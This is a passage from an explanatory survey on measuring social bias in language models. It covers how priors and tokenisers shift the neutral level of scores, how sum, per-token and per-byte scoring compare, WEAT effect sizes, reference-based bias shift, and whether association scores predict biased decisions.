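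A prior measured before tuning may therefore be wrong afterwards. Suppose that with the job hidden, a base model gives "he" a probability of 0.50 and "she" 0.25, and tuning swaps these probabilities. The neutral level of the log ratio of "he" to "she" moves from 0.69 to −0.69. If the tuned model then finds "he" and "she" equally likely in a sentence about pilots, subtracting its own prior gives a score of 0.69 towards men, while subtracting the base model's prior gives 0.69 towards women.

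## How does the tokeniser shift the neutral level?

Two models trained on the same text can have different neutral levels because their tokenisers may split a group term into different numbers of tokens. BERT's tokeniser keeps "Nancy" whole, while those of RoBERTa and GPT-2 split it into "N" and "ancy", as An and Rudinger note in *Nichelle and Nancy* (2023).

Many developers build tokenisers with byte-pair encoding, which starts from single characters or bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new token until the vocabulary reaches a preset size. Common names therefore end up as single tokens, while rare ones stay split into several. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?*, checked 497,583 first names from Florida's voter register against 12 tokenisers. Only 4,052 names were a single token in all 12. DeepSeek's tokeniser kept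 4,998 names whole and Aya's kept 20,020.

Tokenisers split the names of some groups more often than those of others. Among 7,469 common names, 64.8% of those associated with white men were a single token in at least one tokeniser, compared with 12.1% of those associated with Black women. Differences by race and gender remained after controlling for each name's length and its frequency in the register. Tokenisers also split other group terms unevenly. *Exploring the Impact of Training Data Distribution and Subword Tokenization* (2023) found that translation systems split the feminine forms of job titles into more tokens than the masculine forms. *Digital Skin, Digital Bias* (2026) reports that one Mistral tokeniser uses five tokens for the dark skin-tone emoji modifier, while Gemma's and Qwen's use one for each skin tone.

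### Equal probabilities, unequal averages

Suppose one model's tokeniser keeps a name as a single token, with a log-probability of −11. Another model's tokeniser splits the name into three tokens, with log-probabilities of −8, −2 and −1. The total is −11 in both cases, so the two models give the name the same probability. Length normalisation divides each total by the number of tokens, which gives −11 for the first model and −3.67 for the second. The name now looks far more likely in the second model, because the later tokens are easy to predict once the first is known.

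A whole sentence dilutes this effect without removing it. If five more tokens follow the name and add −14, the total is −25 in both models, but the averages are −25/6 = −4.17 and −25/8 = −3.13. The same thing happens within one model if its tokeniser keeps one group's name whole and splits the other's. For two sentences with the same total *L* and with *n*₁ and *n*₂ tokens, the difference between the averages is

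$$L\left(\frac{1}{n_1}-\frac{1}{n_2}\right)$$

This is the neutral level of the averaged score, −1.04 in the example. It depends on the length and probability of each sentence, so subtracting one constant can't correct a whole benchmark.

*Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) found this effect in a grammar test on small open models. Some singular verbs took two tokens, while their plurals took one. After the early stages of training, the average score for the two-token singular was always higher than the score for the one-token plural.

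### Sums depend on the tokeniser too

Adding up the log-probabilities avoids the problem in principle, but not in practice. A different tokeniser should only divide the same total differently among the tokens, as *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments* (2022) points out. Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2025) prove in *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* that this holds for a model that has learned the true probabilities of text, but show that it fails for real models.

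The method compares candidate tokens on either side of the vocabulary cutoff. The tokeniser's algorithm adds tokens one at a time and stops at a set number, such as 32,000. The last candidates added and the first left out are similar in other respects, so a sudden drop in log-probability at the cutoff is the effect of not being a single token. In a model with 57 million parameters, the drop was 2.88, which makes the same characters about 17 times as likely when they form one token. With 850 million parameters, it was about 1, a factor of 2.7. These models are tiny by current standards, and the estimate applies only to words near the cutoff. But the effect didn't shrink during training, and it was about as large at 850 million parameters as at 340 million.

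A sum therefore tends to disadvantage a split name, while an average per token tends to favour it. Dividing by the prior, as Kurita and colleagues do, would cancel the disadvantage if it were the same in every sentence. Lesci and colleagues also found that the log-probabilities of split words varied much more between contexts. Corrected scores for split names may therefore vary more in either direction.

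### When the rest of a name gives it away

Masked models have the opposite problem because of how researchers score sentences with them. These models fill in blanks, so they don't directly give the probability of a sentence. In *Masked Language Model Scoring*, Salazar, Liang and colleagues (2019) work around this by hiding one token at a time, taking its log-probability given all the other tokens, and adding up the results to get the *pseudo-log-likelihood*.

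Kauf and Ivanova (2023), in *A Better Way to Do Masked Language Model Scoring*, show that masking one token at a time inflates the scores of words that the tokeniser splits. BERT's tokeniser splits "souvenir" into "so", "uven" and "ir". When only "so" is masked, it is easy to guess from the other two pieces. The same is true of each piece, so the word gets a high score even where it is unexpected.

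Their correction hides more of the word. To score the first piece, it hides every piece of the word. To score the second, it reveals the first and keeps the rest hidden, and so on to the last piece. All other words in the sentence stay visible. If *s*<sub>w,t</sub> is piece *t* of word *w* in sentence *S*, the corrected score is

$$\mathrm{PLL}(S)=\sum_{w}\sum_{t}\log P\big(s_{w,t}\mid S \text{ without } s_{w,t},\,s_{w,t+1},\dots\big)$$

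For a single word, these terms add up to the log-probability of the whole word given the rest of the sentence, which is also the score a one-token word gets. Kauf and Ivanova also tried a stricter version that hides all the word's pieces whenever it scores one of them. The table compares the three scoring methods for a rare name, using an invented split and invented values.

| Method | "Shan" | "iq" | "ua" | Total |
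|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −2 |
| Corrected | −8 | −2 | −0.5 | −10.5 |
| Stricter | −8 | −7 | −6 | −21 |

A one-token name such as "John" might score −5 under all three methods. The original method makes the rare name look more likely than "John", and the correction makes it look less likely. The stricter version makes the name look rarer than it is because it scores "iq" and "ua" as if they were unrelated to "Shan".

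On 782 pairs of short sentences, the original method gave sentences with more tokens higher scores on average, although longer sentences should be less likely. The correction restored the expected pattern, and its scores tracked word frequency most closely and agreed much better with GPT-2's. On BLiMP, a grammar benchmark, it raised RoBERTa-base's accuracy from 85.4% to 86.7%. Names split into several tokens still have one advantage, because the number of blanks reveals the number of tokens in the missing word. Three blanks, for example, rule out every one-token name.

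CrowS-Pairs avoids the worst of this because it never scores the names, but it can still be affected when the tokeniser splits an attribute word. If the visible pieces make the hidden piece easy to predict whichever group the sentence is about, the attribute adds almost nothing to the difference between groups, and the result depends mainly on less relevant words.

### Goan group terms in English and Konkani

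*AmchiBias* (Barbosa, Padó and Weeber, 2026) applied the corrected score to group terms that tokenisers are likely to split. Its 313 sentence pairs are about groups in the Indian state of Goa, such as castes, occupations and speakers of different languages. Each pair has an English and a Konkani version, Konkani being the state's official language, and the two sentences in a pair differ only in the group they name ("Many Chardo own ancestral houses" and "Many Gaudas own ancestral houses"). Like StereoSet, *AmchiBias* also measured how often a model preferred a meaningful sentence to a nonsensical one, such as "Seven clouds argued about the color of Wednesday". It used the stereotyped sentence as the meaningful one.

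| Model | Preference rate, English | Preference rate, Konkani | Beats nonsense, English | Beats nonsense, Konkani |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT | 53.4% | 50.5% | 76.4% | 43.5% |
| XLM-RoBERTa | 61.0% | 53.4% | 82.4% | 52.7% |
| MuRIL | 62.3% | 50.2% | 94.6% | 79.9% |
| IndicBERT-v1 | 50.2% | 49.5% | 88.6% | 83.1% |
| IndicBERT-v2 | 62.3% | 49.2% | 93.0% | 91.4% |

The measure of fragmentation is the average number of tokens per group term. In English it was 1.82 for IndicBERT-v2, 1.91 for MuRIL, 2.23 for mBERT and 2.50 for IndicBERT-v1. Models that split the terms less had higher preference rates, with a correlation of −0.82. This is weak evidence, because with five models a correlation must exceed about 0.88 in absolute value to be significant at the 5% level. The models also differ in other ways, including parameter count. IndicBERT-v1 has 18 million parameters and the others have at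 least 178 million. In Konkani, the correlation was positive, at 0.43.

Barbosa and colleagues conclude that fragmentation doesn't explain the low Konkani rates. IndicBERT-v2 uses 2.09 tokens per term in Konkani, fewer than mBERT does in English, and still scores 49.2%. But an average over all terms can't show whether the two terms in a pair differ in token count, which would shift the neutral level for that pair.

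The nonsense check is more informative because it shows that mBERT and XLM-RoBERTa can barely process Konkani, so their rates near 50% don't measure bias. The other three models can process it, and Barbosa and colleagues attribute their rates to a lack of knowledge about Goa. For two of them, opposite preferences on different topics are at least part of the reason. In Konkani, IndicBERT-v2 scores the stereotype higher in 65.5% of pairs about occupation and 33.3% of pairs about language, while MuRIL's rates are 34.5% and 69.7%. All four rates differ significantly from 50%.

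Another weakness of the English results is that the score, by the paper's formula, covers the whole sentence, including the group term, which CrowS-Pairs leaves out. A familiar name therefore raises the score regardless of the rest of the sentence. MuRIL and IndicBERT-v2 had preference rates 16 and 20 percentage points higher for groups known throughout India, such as Catholics, than for groups known mainly in Goa. Barbosa and colleagues take this as a sign that the models learned stereotypes from text about India in general, but the models may just assign higher probability to better-known names.

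No scoring method can recover letters that the tokeniser discards. IndicBERT-v1's tokeniser drops vowel signs from Konkani names and loses three of the five syllables in the word for fishermen.

### Does token count affect how models treat names?

Even a test that doesn't score the name can be affected by its tokens, if the model processes split names differently. An and Rudinger examined this in BERT, which they trained to answer multiple-choice questions about social situations. For each of 686 first names, they measured how often the model chose wrong answers containing particular words, such as "violent". They then tried to identify a name's group from this pattern alone. An accuracy of 50% would mean that the model treated two groups alike.

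Accuracy was close to 100% for most comparisons, both when the names differed in race but not token count and when they differed in token count but not race or gender. The results for RoBERTa and GPT-2 were weaker. Token count may partly have stood in for frequency, since rare names have more tokens and the researchers grouped names only by race, gender and token count.

Nayeem and Rafiei tested newer models with closer matching. They formed 200 pairs of names of the same race and gender, similar in length and in frequency in the voter register. In each pair, one name was a single token in Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Ministral-3-3B, and the other was two or three tokens. They designed the test on half the pairs and ran it on the other half. Each prompt described a person in one of four settings, such as a job application or a medical assessment. They then read the probabilities of relevant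 adjectives from a middle layer.

Averaged over the models, adjectives that fit the setting's main concept were 2 to 3 percentage points more probable after one-token names than after names split into several tokens. In the job setting these adjectives described competence, but in the medical setting they included "worried" and "ill", so one-token names didn't simply get more favourable words. Ministral showed the reverse in the lending setting. At the models' output, the gap shrank for fellowships and reversed for hiring and medical assessment. Nayeem and Rafiei make no causal claim because they couldn't observe how often each name occurred in the training text.

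A third test found little effect. In *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026) collected 300,000 answers from small chat models asked to choose which of two names fitted a sentence. The names the models chose most often had about as many tokens as the average name. But all the names were among the 500 most popular for their sex and decade, so few were probably split into many tokens. The prompt also showed both names, so the model only had to copy one of them.

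### A one-token noun in place of a longer group term

A control such as "people" is a single token in most English vocabularies, whereas "internally displaced people" takes at least three. If the noun comes first in both a stereotype and its counter-stereotype, the effect of this difference in length cancels between them when token scores are summed, but not when they are averaged.

Suppose a three-token group term has a log-probability of −12 and "people" has −6. The rest of the stereotyped sentence has 6 tokens and a log-probability of −20, and the rest of the counter-stereotype has 12 tokens and a log-probability of −30. The log-probabilities of the rest of each sentence are the same after either noun, so the model has no association for the metric to measure.

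| Sentence | Group, sum | "People", sum | Difference in sums | Difference in averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotype | −32 | −26 | −6 | 0.16 |
| Counter-stereotype | −42 | −36 | −6 | −0.03 |

The sums correctly show no preference, while the averages favour the stereotype by 0.19. The extra tokens make up a larger share of the shorter sentence, so they change its average more.

Even with sums, "people" doesn't control for any effect that splitting the group term has on how a model processes the rest of the sentence. A neutral phrase with as many tokens as the group term, such as "ordinary local people", would be a closer match, but it has its own associations. Researchers would also have to check that the token counts match for each tokeniser.

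### Sums, averages per token and averages per byte

Dividing by bytes is the usual alternative to dividing by tokens. A byte is a unit of storage, and an English letter takes one, a Cyrillic letter two and a Devanagari character three, whichever model is used. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) says this method removes the dependence on the tokeniser. *Beyond Metrics* (2024) explains that two models that give every text the same total log-probability also get the same score per byte, but not necessarily per token.

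*Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) shows that the score per byte still depends on the tokeniser. The argument uses untrained models, which give every token in the vocabulary about the same probability. With a vocabulary of 32,000, each token has a log-probability of about −10.37. A six-letter name then scores −1.73 per byte if the tokeniser keeps it as one token and −5.19 if it splits the name into three, although the model has learned nothing about either version. The score per token is −10.37 in both cases.

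| Score | Two names with equal totals, one split | Untrained model, one name split |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | Equal | Split name scores lower |
| Average per token | Split name scores higher | Equal |
| Average per byte | Equal | Split name scores lower |
| Only the words after the name | Equal | Equal |

The table assumes that the names have the same number of letters and are followed by the same words with the same probabilities. In a related result on comparing models, Schaeffer and Koyejo prove that no metric can at once give its best score only to the true probabilities, give identical predictions the same score, and give all untrained models the same score.

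Averaging per byte also favours long spellings. Suppose two sentences each have a total log-probability of −25, and they differ only in that one starts with "Ann" and the other with "Christopher". If 30 bytes follow each name, the averages are −0.76 and −0.61. This error is the same in every model that gives those totals. Neither per-token nor per-byte averaging is a good remedy when the claims differ in length. Makovska and colleagues found that both favoured the longer counter-stereotypes in WarBias.

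The safest way to compare two groups is to put the group term first and score only the words after it. These words normally have the same tokens in both sentences, so dividing by tokens or bytes changes only the scale. When the claims differ, researchers need a control with summed scores, or they can adjust for length statistically. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* adjusts for length by estimating how a model's choices between two texts depend on their difference in token count, then reporting the result expected at equal length. On one test of paired scenarios, every model favoured the longer text, but the adjustment changed accuracy by at most 3 percentage points. The method fails if one group's term is always longer by the same amount, because it cannot then separate the effects of group and length.

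### Experiments that change only the tokeniser

The cleanest evidence would come from models that differ only in their tokeniser, and two studies use such models. For *TokSuite*, Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025) trained 14 models with the same architecture, data sources and starting values, and tested how well they handle typing errors and unusual spellings. *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) compares how well 123 models, with 54 tokenisers between them, predict text in different languages. No published study appears to have run a stereotype test on either set, so the size of the tokeniser's effect on a preference rate is unknown.

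The *TokSuite* models are public, so researchers could run CrowS-Pairs on them. The models differ in the amount of text they were trained on as well as in their tokenisers. Altıntaş and colleagues trained each one on about 100 billion tokens, which is roughly 100 gigabytes of text for a tokeniser that works on single bytes and 471 gigabytes for Gemma 2's. Any gap in bias scores would also have to exceed the ordinary variation between training runs to be evidence of a tokeniser effect.

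The closest existing experiment is in *Tokenization Matters* (Ovalle, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2023), which studied new gender-neutral pronouns such as "xe". Tokenisers split many forms of these pronouns. For example, "xir" becomes "x" and "ir". Each test sentence first stated a person's pronouns, and the model then had to choose the right one. Before further training, small open models chose correctly in at least 72% of cases for "he" and fewer than 1% for "xe". Further training with the ordinary tokeniser raised accuracy for the new pronouns to 14.1%. Further training with a separate token for each form raised it to as much as 58.4%.

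That small change to the vocabulary has a large effect on whether a model can use a pronoun correctly, but the result doesn't show whether the model links the pronoun with a stereotype. A model that can't use "xe" may still get a bias score for people who use the pronoun, and that score could reflect the unfamiliar tokens more than any attitude in the training text.

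## Can bias scores from two models be compared?

Models have different neutral levels because their training text and tokenisers differ, so the same score can mean different things in two models. In the invented example below, two models continue a sentence about a pilot, and a positive log ratio means that "he" is more likely than "she".

| Log ratio of "he" to "she" | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
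| "Pilot" visible | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| "Pilot" hidden | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Corrected for the prior | 0.2 | 0.4 |

Model A leans twice as far towards men as model B when both are measured from the same fixed zero, but only half as far when each has its own zero. With the fixed zero, A's general preference for "he" counts as an association with pilots, although it may reflect only how common the word is. Separate zeros remove that preference even if it is a bias, so the comparison can't reveal a male default that both models share.

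Bias scores are also harder to compare when the models differ in ability, because low ability can make a model look neutral. Yahia and colleagues compared OLMo 2's bias scores with how well it predicted text at 40 points in its training. The two were more strongly correlated over the first 10 points than over all 40, on both CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet.

Researchers have tried to make models comparable by rescaling each model's scores or by measuring change from a reference model. A more limited option is to compare only directions, gaps and ranks.

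### Dividing by a model's own spread

Raw WEAT scores don't have the same range in every model. Schröder, Schulz and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Properties of cosine based bias scores for word embeddings*, show this by rewriting the score of a single word *t* as

$$s(t,A,B)=\|\mathbf{g}\|\,\cos(\mathbf{t},\mathbf{g}),\qquad \mathbf{g}=\hat{\mathbf{a}}-\hat{\mathbf{b}}$$

where **â** and **b̂** are the averages of the vectors in lists A and B, after scaling each vector to length 1. A cosine is never above 1, so the highest possible score is the length of **g**, which is the distance between the two averages. If A and B contain male and female words, that distance depends on how far apart the model places the genders, whichever job title *t* is. A score of 0.1 is large in a model where the maximum is 0.2 and small in one where it is 1.

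For 25 pairs of gender words, Schröder and colleagues report distances from 0.198 in DistilRoBERTa to 5.206 in XLNet, both models of the BERT generation. The distance can't exceed 2 under their formula, so the XLNet figure probably comes from vectors that were not scaled to length 1. The true range of maximum scores is likely to be narrower.

Dividing by the standard deviation gives WEAT's effect size the same range in every model, but equal effect sizes can come from very different gaps. In the next table, Model A has the scores from the "nurse" and "engineer" example at the start, and the other two models are variations on it.

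| Model | Scores of female terms | Scores of male terms | Gap between averages | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.25, 0.15 | 0.05, −0.05 | 0.20 | 1.79 |
| B | 0.025, 0.015 | 0.005, −0.005 | 0.02 | 1.79 |
| C | 0.50, −0.10 | 0.30, −0.30 | 0.20 | 0.63 |

B has a tenth of A's gap but the same effect size. The rescaling is right if B's cosines all fall in a narrow range, including those of unrelated words, but it hides a real difference if B links women with nursing more weakly. The effect size can't distinguish these cases because it uses only the words in the test. C has the same gap as A but a much smaller effect size, because its scores vary more within each group.

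Schröder and colleagues found a similar problem in DistilBERT, a small version of BERT. With a short list of job titles, the scores of stereotypically male and female jobs were clearly separate. With a longer list, the scores overlapped slightly, yet the effect size was higher. The researchers conclude that WEAT can confirm that a bias exists but can't measure how large it is. They add that a very large difference between two effect sizes may still be informative.

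The effect size also implicitly gives each model its own zero. *The SAME score* (2022) proves that the effect size is not "skew-sensitive", so it can miss a lean shared by all the words in the test. Adding 0.3 to every score in the table would leave all three effect sizes unchanged. If every word has the same score, the standard deviation is 0 and the effect size is undefined, although 0 would be the obvious answer.

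Researchers nevertheless average and compare effect sizes across models. In *Evaluating Biased Attitude Associations of Language Models in an Intersectional Context*, Omrani Sabbaghi, Wolfe and Caliskan (2023) measured how pleasant the word "person" became in five language models when words such as "transgender" preceded it. The average effect size was 0.60 for "cisgender" against "transgender" and 0.48 for "affluent" against "destitute". They conclude that the largest and best-performing model was also more biased. That may be true, but a better model may also represent pleasantness more consistently. Its scores would then vary less, which would raise its effect size even if the gap between groups stayed the same.

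They also cite the usual thresholds for Cohen's *d*, a standard effect size in psychology, where 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The ordinary Cohen's *d* divides by the spread within the groups, while WEAT divides by the spread of all the scores together. The results are close for small effects but far apart for large ones. Model A has a within-group spread of 0.05, so its WEAT effect size of 1.79 corresponds to a Cohen's *d* of 4. A WEAT effect size of 1.95 would correspond to 8.8. Two models with these scores look nearly equal on WEAT's scale, but one gap is more than twice the other relative to the variation within groups.

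### Shares of probability within a word list

Hodel, West and Caliskan (2026), in *RPAM*, rescale probabilities instead of cosines. Their Relative Probability Association Metric gives a model a short text such as "These words are associated: man and", then reads the score *z* that the model assigns to each word on a list of *n* attributes as the next word. The association between target *t* and attribute *v*ᵢ is

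$$p(v_i,t)=\frac{e^{z(v_i,t)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}e^{z(v_j,t)}}$$

For single-token words, this is the attribute's share of the probability that the model gives to the whole list. Suppose that after "man" a model gives "math" a probability of 0.004, "algebra" 0.001, "poetry" 0.002 and "art" 0.003. The total is 0.010, so the shares are 0.4, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Another model might give each word a tenth of that probability because it gives more to words outside the list, but the shares would be the same.

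If a model had no preference among the words, each would get a share of 1/*n*, here 0.25. This chance level is the same for every model, but it isn't necessarily the neutral level. A common word such as "art" may have a share above 0.25 after every target. Comparing its share after "man" with its share after "woman" is therefore safer than comparing either share with 0.25.

To measure how strongly a model associates a text with pleasantness, Hodel and colleagues compare the shares of 25 pleasant and 25 unpleasant words, each with a chance level of 0.02. To classify film reviews as positive or negative, they set the cut-off at each model's median score. This is reasonable for their reviews, which they had balanced to contain 428 of each kind. A median cut-off would be misleading for social groups, because it would classify half of them as positive in every model, even one that linked all of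 them with unpleasant words.

Hodel and colleagues tested the metric on GPT-2, Mistral-7B and its chat version, Mistral-7B-Instruct. They found all ten associations from the original WEAT study in all three models. The metric's scores for the pleasantness of 399 words had rank correlations of 0.67 to 0.71 with human ratings. Using shares instead of plain probabilities seems to matter a great deal. With one template, the correlation for GPT-2 was 0.85 with shares and 0.02 with plain probabilities.

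The GPT-2 results probably make the metric look better than it is, because Hodel and colleagues chose their templates by testing variations on GPT-2 with the same kinds of human data. They also say the version with plain probabilities is similar to the metric of Kurita and colleagues, but that metric divides by the prior. The figure of 0.02 is therefore not evidence against the prior correction.

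They then asked Mistral-7B-Instruct to rate the pleasantness of the words from 1 to 5, and got usable answers for 398. The metric's scores correlated with these ratings at 0.73. Human ratings correlated with them at 0.89, so they predicted the model's answers better than the model's own probabilities did. Most of the words also have nothing to do with social groups.

The 0.73 is a correlation across words within one model, so it doesn't show that the model with the higher score for a stereotype will act on it more than another model will. For tests of groups, Hodel and colleagues use WEAT's formula to turn the shares into an effect size, so equal results can again come from unequal gaps.

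### Measuring change from a reference model

Another option is to use one model's score as the zero for another. *Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States* (Jeliński, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) does this for models before and after fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples. The method averages hidden states, the lists of numbers that a model computes internally as it processes text, over a sentence to get a vector **e**. Fine-tuning can stretch and distort the whole space of these vectors, so vectors from the two versions aren't directly comparable.

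A *relative representation* describes a sentence by its similarity to a fixed set of other sentences, called anchors. For a sentence *x* and anchors *a*₁ to *a*ₘ, it is

$$\mathbf{r}(x)=\big[\cos(\mathbf{e}(x),\mathbf{e}(a_1)),\dots,\cos(\mathbf{e}(x),\mathbf{e}(a_m))\big]$$

Each model computes its own similarities to the anchors, but the tenth number is always the similarity to the tenth anchor. Jeliński and colleagues used 1,000 neutral anchors, such as "Women use technology in their daily routines".

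For each group, they took 50 neutral sentences and measured their distance from 100 positive and 100 negative sentences in this new space. The bias *B* is the average distance from the negative sentences minus the average distance from the positive ones, so a higher value means that the group is closer to the positive ones. The *bias shift* is

$$\Delta B = B_{\text{audited}} - B_{\text{reference}}$$

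Suppose a group's average distances in the original model are 5.3 from the negative sentences and 5.0 from the positive ones, so *B* is 0.3. After fine-tuning, the distances are 5.1 and 5.2, so *B* is −0.1. The bias shift is −0.4, and the group has moved towards the negative sentences. If the wording of the test adds the same amount to *B* in both versions, that amount cancels out of the shift.

To test whether the shift tracks behaviour, Jeliński and colleagues fine-tuned versions of Mistral, Llama and Gemma on either harmless examples or a set that was half harmful. They mixed the weights of the two resulting models in different proportions to make seven versions, ranging from safe to harmful. They repeated this with LoRA, which uses less compute because it trains only a small set of added weights. They compared the bias shift with changes in three tests of the models' output: harmful replies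 (WildGuardMix), agreement with stereotypes (DecodingTrust) and toxic statements about groups (ToxiGen). The table gives the correlations, which should be negative because a lower Δ*B* means more bias.

| Model and training | WildGuardMix | DecodingTrust | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, full | −0.67 | −0.82 | −0.19 |
| Mistral, LoRA | −0.61 | −0.77 | −0.43 |
| Llama, full | −0.68 | −0.84 | −0.62 |
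| Llama, LoRA | −0.65 | −0.75 | −0.50 |
| Gemma, full | −0.37 | −0.34 | −0.31 |
| Gemma, LoRA | −0.04 | −0.14 | −0.25 |

Fifteen of the 18 correlations are significant by the usual test, but that test treats the groups within one model version as independent. When Jeliński and colleagues resampled whole versions instead, the interval excluded zero for 14. Gemma had the weakest results and also failed a basic check, because two Gemma versions trained on the same data differed more than two trained on different data. This may be because Gemma is the smallest of the three models, but the experiment didn't isolate the cause.

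The relationship looks smooth partly because the weights were mixed. When Jeliński and colleagues trained 21 separate Llama versions on data with different shares of harmful examples, most of the change occurred between 0% and 10%. The average bias shift fell from 0.270 to −0.018, and the DecodingTrust score, relative to the original model, rose from 0.04 to 0.50. Among versions with at least 10% harmful data, the correlation was only about −0.22. The method can therefore detect harmful training, but not how much of the data was harmful. It also doesn't reliably identify which groups the training affected. Part of the shift may also reflect a change in how readily the model refuses requests.

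Even a perfect bias shift would measure only change. A model compared with itself scores 0 however biased it is, and a fall from 0.3 to −0.1 gives the same result as a fall from −0.3 to −0.7. The reference doesn't have to be the original model. A LoRA version worked as the reference for fully fine-tuned versions of the same model in 8 of 9 settings. But these versions share an origin, and the study did not compare Llama with Mistral. A developer can use the method to check whether an update made a model worse, but it can't show which of two unrelated models is less biased.

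### Comparing directions, gaps and ranks

The most cautious option is to check only whether two models order groups the same way, without converting their scores to a common scale. If both models associate veterans with "unreliable" more strongly than they do students, that agreement doesn't depend on a common zero or unit. With many groups, one can rank them within each model and compare the rankings. These rankings are at least as robust as the gaps between the groups' scores, which are unaffected by a change of control if the groups share the same one.

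A one-point gap between scores does not mean the same thing in every model. In *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, Abdullah X (2026) had eight models score 192 invented applicants for university places, jobs, research fellowships and legal aid. Each application appeared with an elite Chilean surname, a common one or no name, and a scoring rule determined the right result. DeepSeek V3.2 ranked the applications almost exactly as the rule did (correlation 0.97), but its scores were off by an average of 58 points, compared with 1.4 for Gemini 3.6 Flash.

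The choice of unit can change which model has the larger gap. GPT-5.4 Mini scored elite surnames 1.37 points below common ones, and Llama 4 Maverick scored them 0.15 points above. Llama's gap was about a ninth the size of GPT-5.4 Mini's in points, but about twice as large in standard deviations (0.10 versus 0.05). The directions are the same in either unit, but GPT-5.4 Mini's isn't reliable because its interval, −4.1 to 1.1 points, includes zero.

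The same study shows an advantage of comparing groups with each other instead of with a neutral version. Qwen 3.7 Max scored applicants with elite surnames 2.7 points lower than applicants without a name, and those with common surnames 3.3 points lower. With the nameless version as the zero, the model looks biased against both groups, though it may give lower scores when any name is present. Comparing the two groups with each other gives a gap of 0.5 points, which is not significant.

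*A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the language of a test changed the size of biases about politicians, countries and companies, but not their direction. This fits the idea that direction is more stable than size, but the finding is about languages, and models may differ in ways that languages don't.

Ranks don't show how large the differences are. Two models could rank thirty nationalities identically even if the probabilities differ by a factor of 1.01 in one model and 1,000 in the other. Ranking the models themselves from most to least biased again requires a common scale. Cabello and colleagues scored thirteen older masked models on links between gender and occupations, using the prior-corrected metric and two versions of WEAT. ALBERT-xxlarge had the highest score on one version of WEAT but the score closest to zero on the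 prior-corrected metric. BERT-base-uncased ranked first on the other version of WEAT and second to last on the first.

### Do association scores predict behaviour?

A common scale matters more because a higher association score does not reliably go with more biased behaviour, at least in systems built on word vectors. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, using hundreds of models in English and Spanish. They raised or lowered the bias in the vectors, recalculated the WEAT effect size, and used the vectors to build systems that detect hate speech and, in English only, systems that work out whom a pronoun refers to. The effect size had a moderately high correlation with the systems' bias in a handful of conditions, but no correlation or a negative one in most.

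Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, object that the two measurements often concerned different biases. For example, one WEAT test measured gender associations with mathematics and the arts, while the pronoun test was about occupations. When they took the words for the association test from each application's test data, they found moderate to high correlations for some applications and little or none for others. The mismatch therefore explains part of the earlier failure, but matching the words doesn't make the score a reliable predictor.

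The effect size may also be part of the problem. Schröder and colleagues ask whether cosine-based scores have performed poorly because of flaws in particular formulas rather than the vectors themselves. A correlation based on effect sizes can be weak if the effect sizes vary with the spread of the scores instead of the gap.

Cabello and colleagues object instead that Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues measured how well a system handles sentences about women and men, whereas fairness to users would mean working equally well on sentences written by women and men. Their own study also found no correlation between association scores and fairness to users, so their objection limits the scope of the earlier result but doesn't support using association scores to predict fairness.

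Felkner and colleagues found a similar result when they compared token probabilities with inferences. Across eighteen versions of six older models, the preference rate explained at most 33% of the variation in the bias of inferences. For RoBERTa-base, training meant to reduce bias lowered the preference rate from 69.2% to 54.3% but raised the rate on the inference test from 73.5% to 77.7%. The word used for the majority group, such as "straight" or "cis", was also among the strongest influences on the token-probability scores. This influence comes from the test's reference point, and there is little reason to expect it to predict behaviour.

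Abdullah X's study is the most direct test on current models. Besides scoring applicants, each model distributed 100 points among levels of university prestige and types of school for a person with a given surname. Elite surnames got between 6 and 62 more points for high status than common surnames. In all eight models, they also got more than rare surnames without elite associations, so the rarity of elite surnames doesn't fully explain the result.

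These associations barely affected the decisions. In five of the eight models, the difference in decisions between elite and common surnames was shown to be within 0.1 standard deviations of zero. Gemini 3.6 Flash had the strongest association, 62 points, but a difference in decisions of −0.01 points. Across the eight models, the correlation between the two measures was 0.20 and the rank correlation was 0.07, so ranking the models by association would have been almost useless for predicting their ranking by decisions.

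With eight models, the data are compatible with a true correlation anywhere between about −0.6 and 0.8. There was also little to predict, because hardly any of the models used the surname. Every application contained the relevant evidence, and most versions of the task specified how to weight it. An association might matter more when evidence is missing, as in the ambiguous questions of BBQ. The study still shows that a strong association can have almost no effect on a decision, so discrimination can't be inferred from the association score alone.

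Jeliński and colleagues have more encouraging evidence because they compare versions of the same model, which keeps most other things equal. They correlate changes in association with changes in output, so their findings don't conflict with the weak results across unrelated models. To choose between two unrelated models for screening applicants, it is better to compare their decisions on the same applications. Acceptance rates also have the same unit in both models, so a gap of five percentage points between two groups means five more acceptances per hundred applicants in either model.
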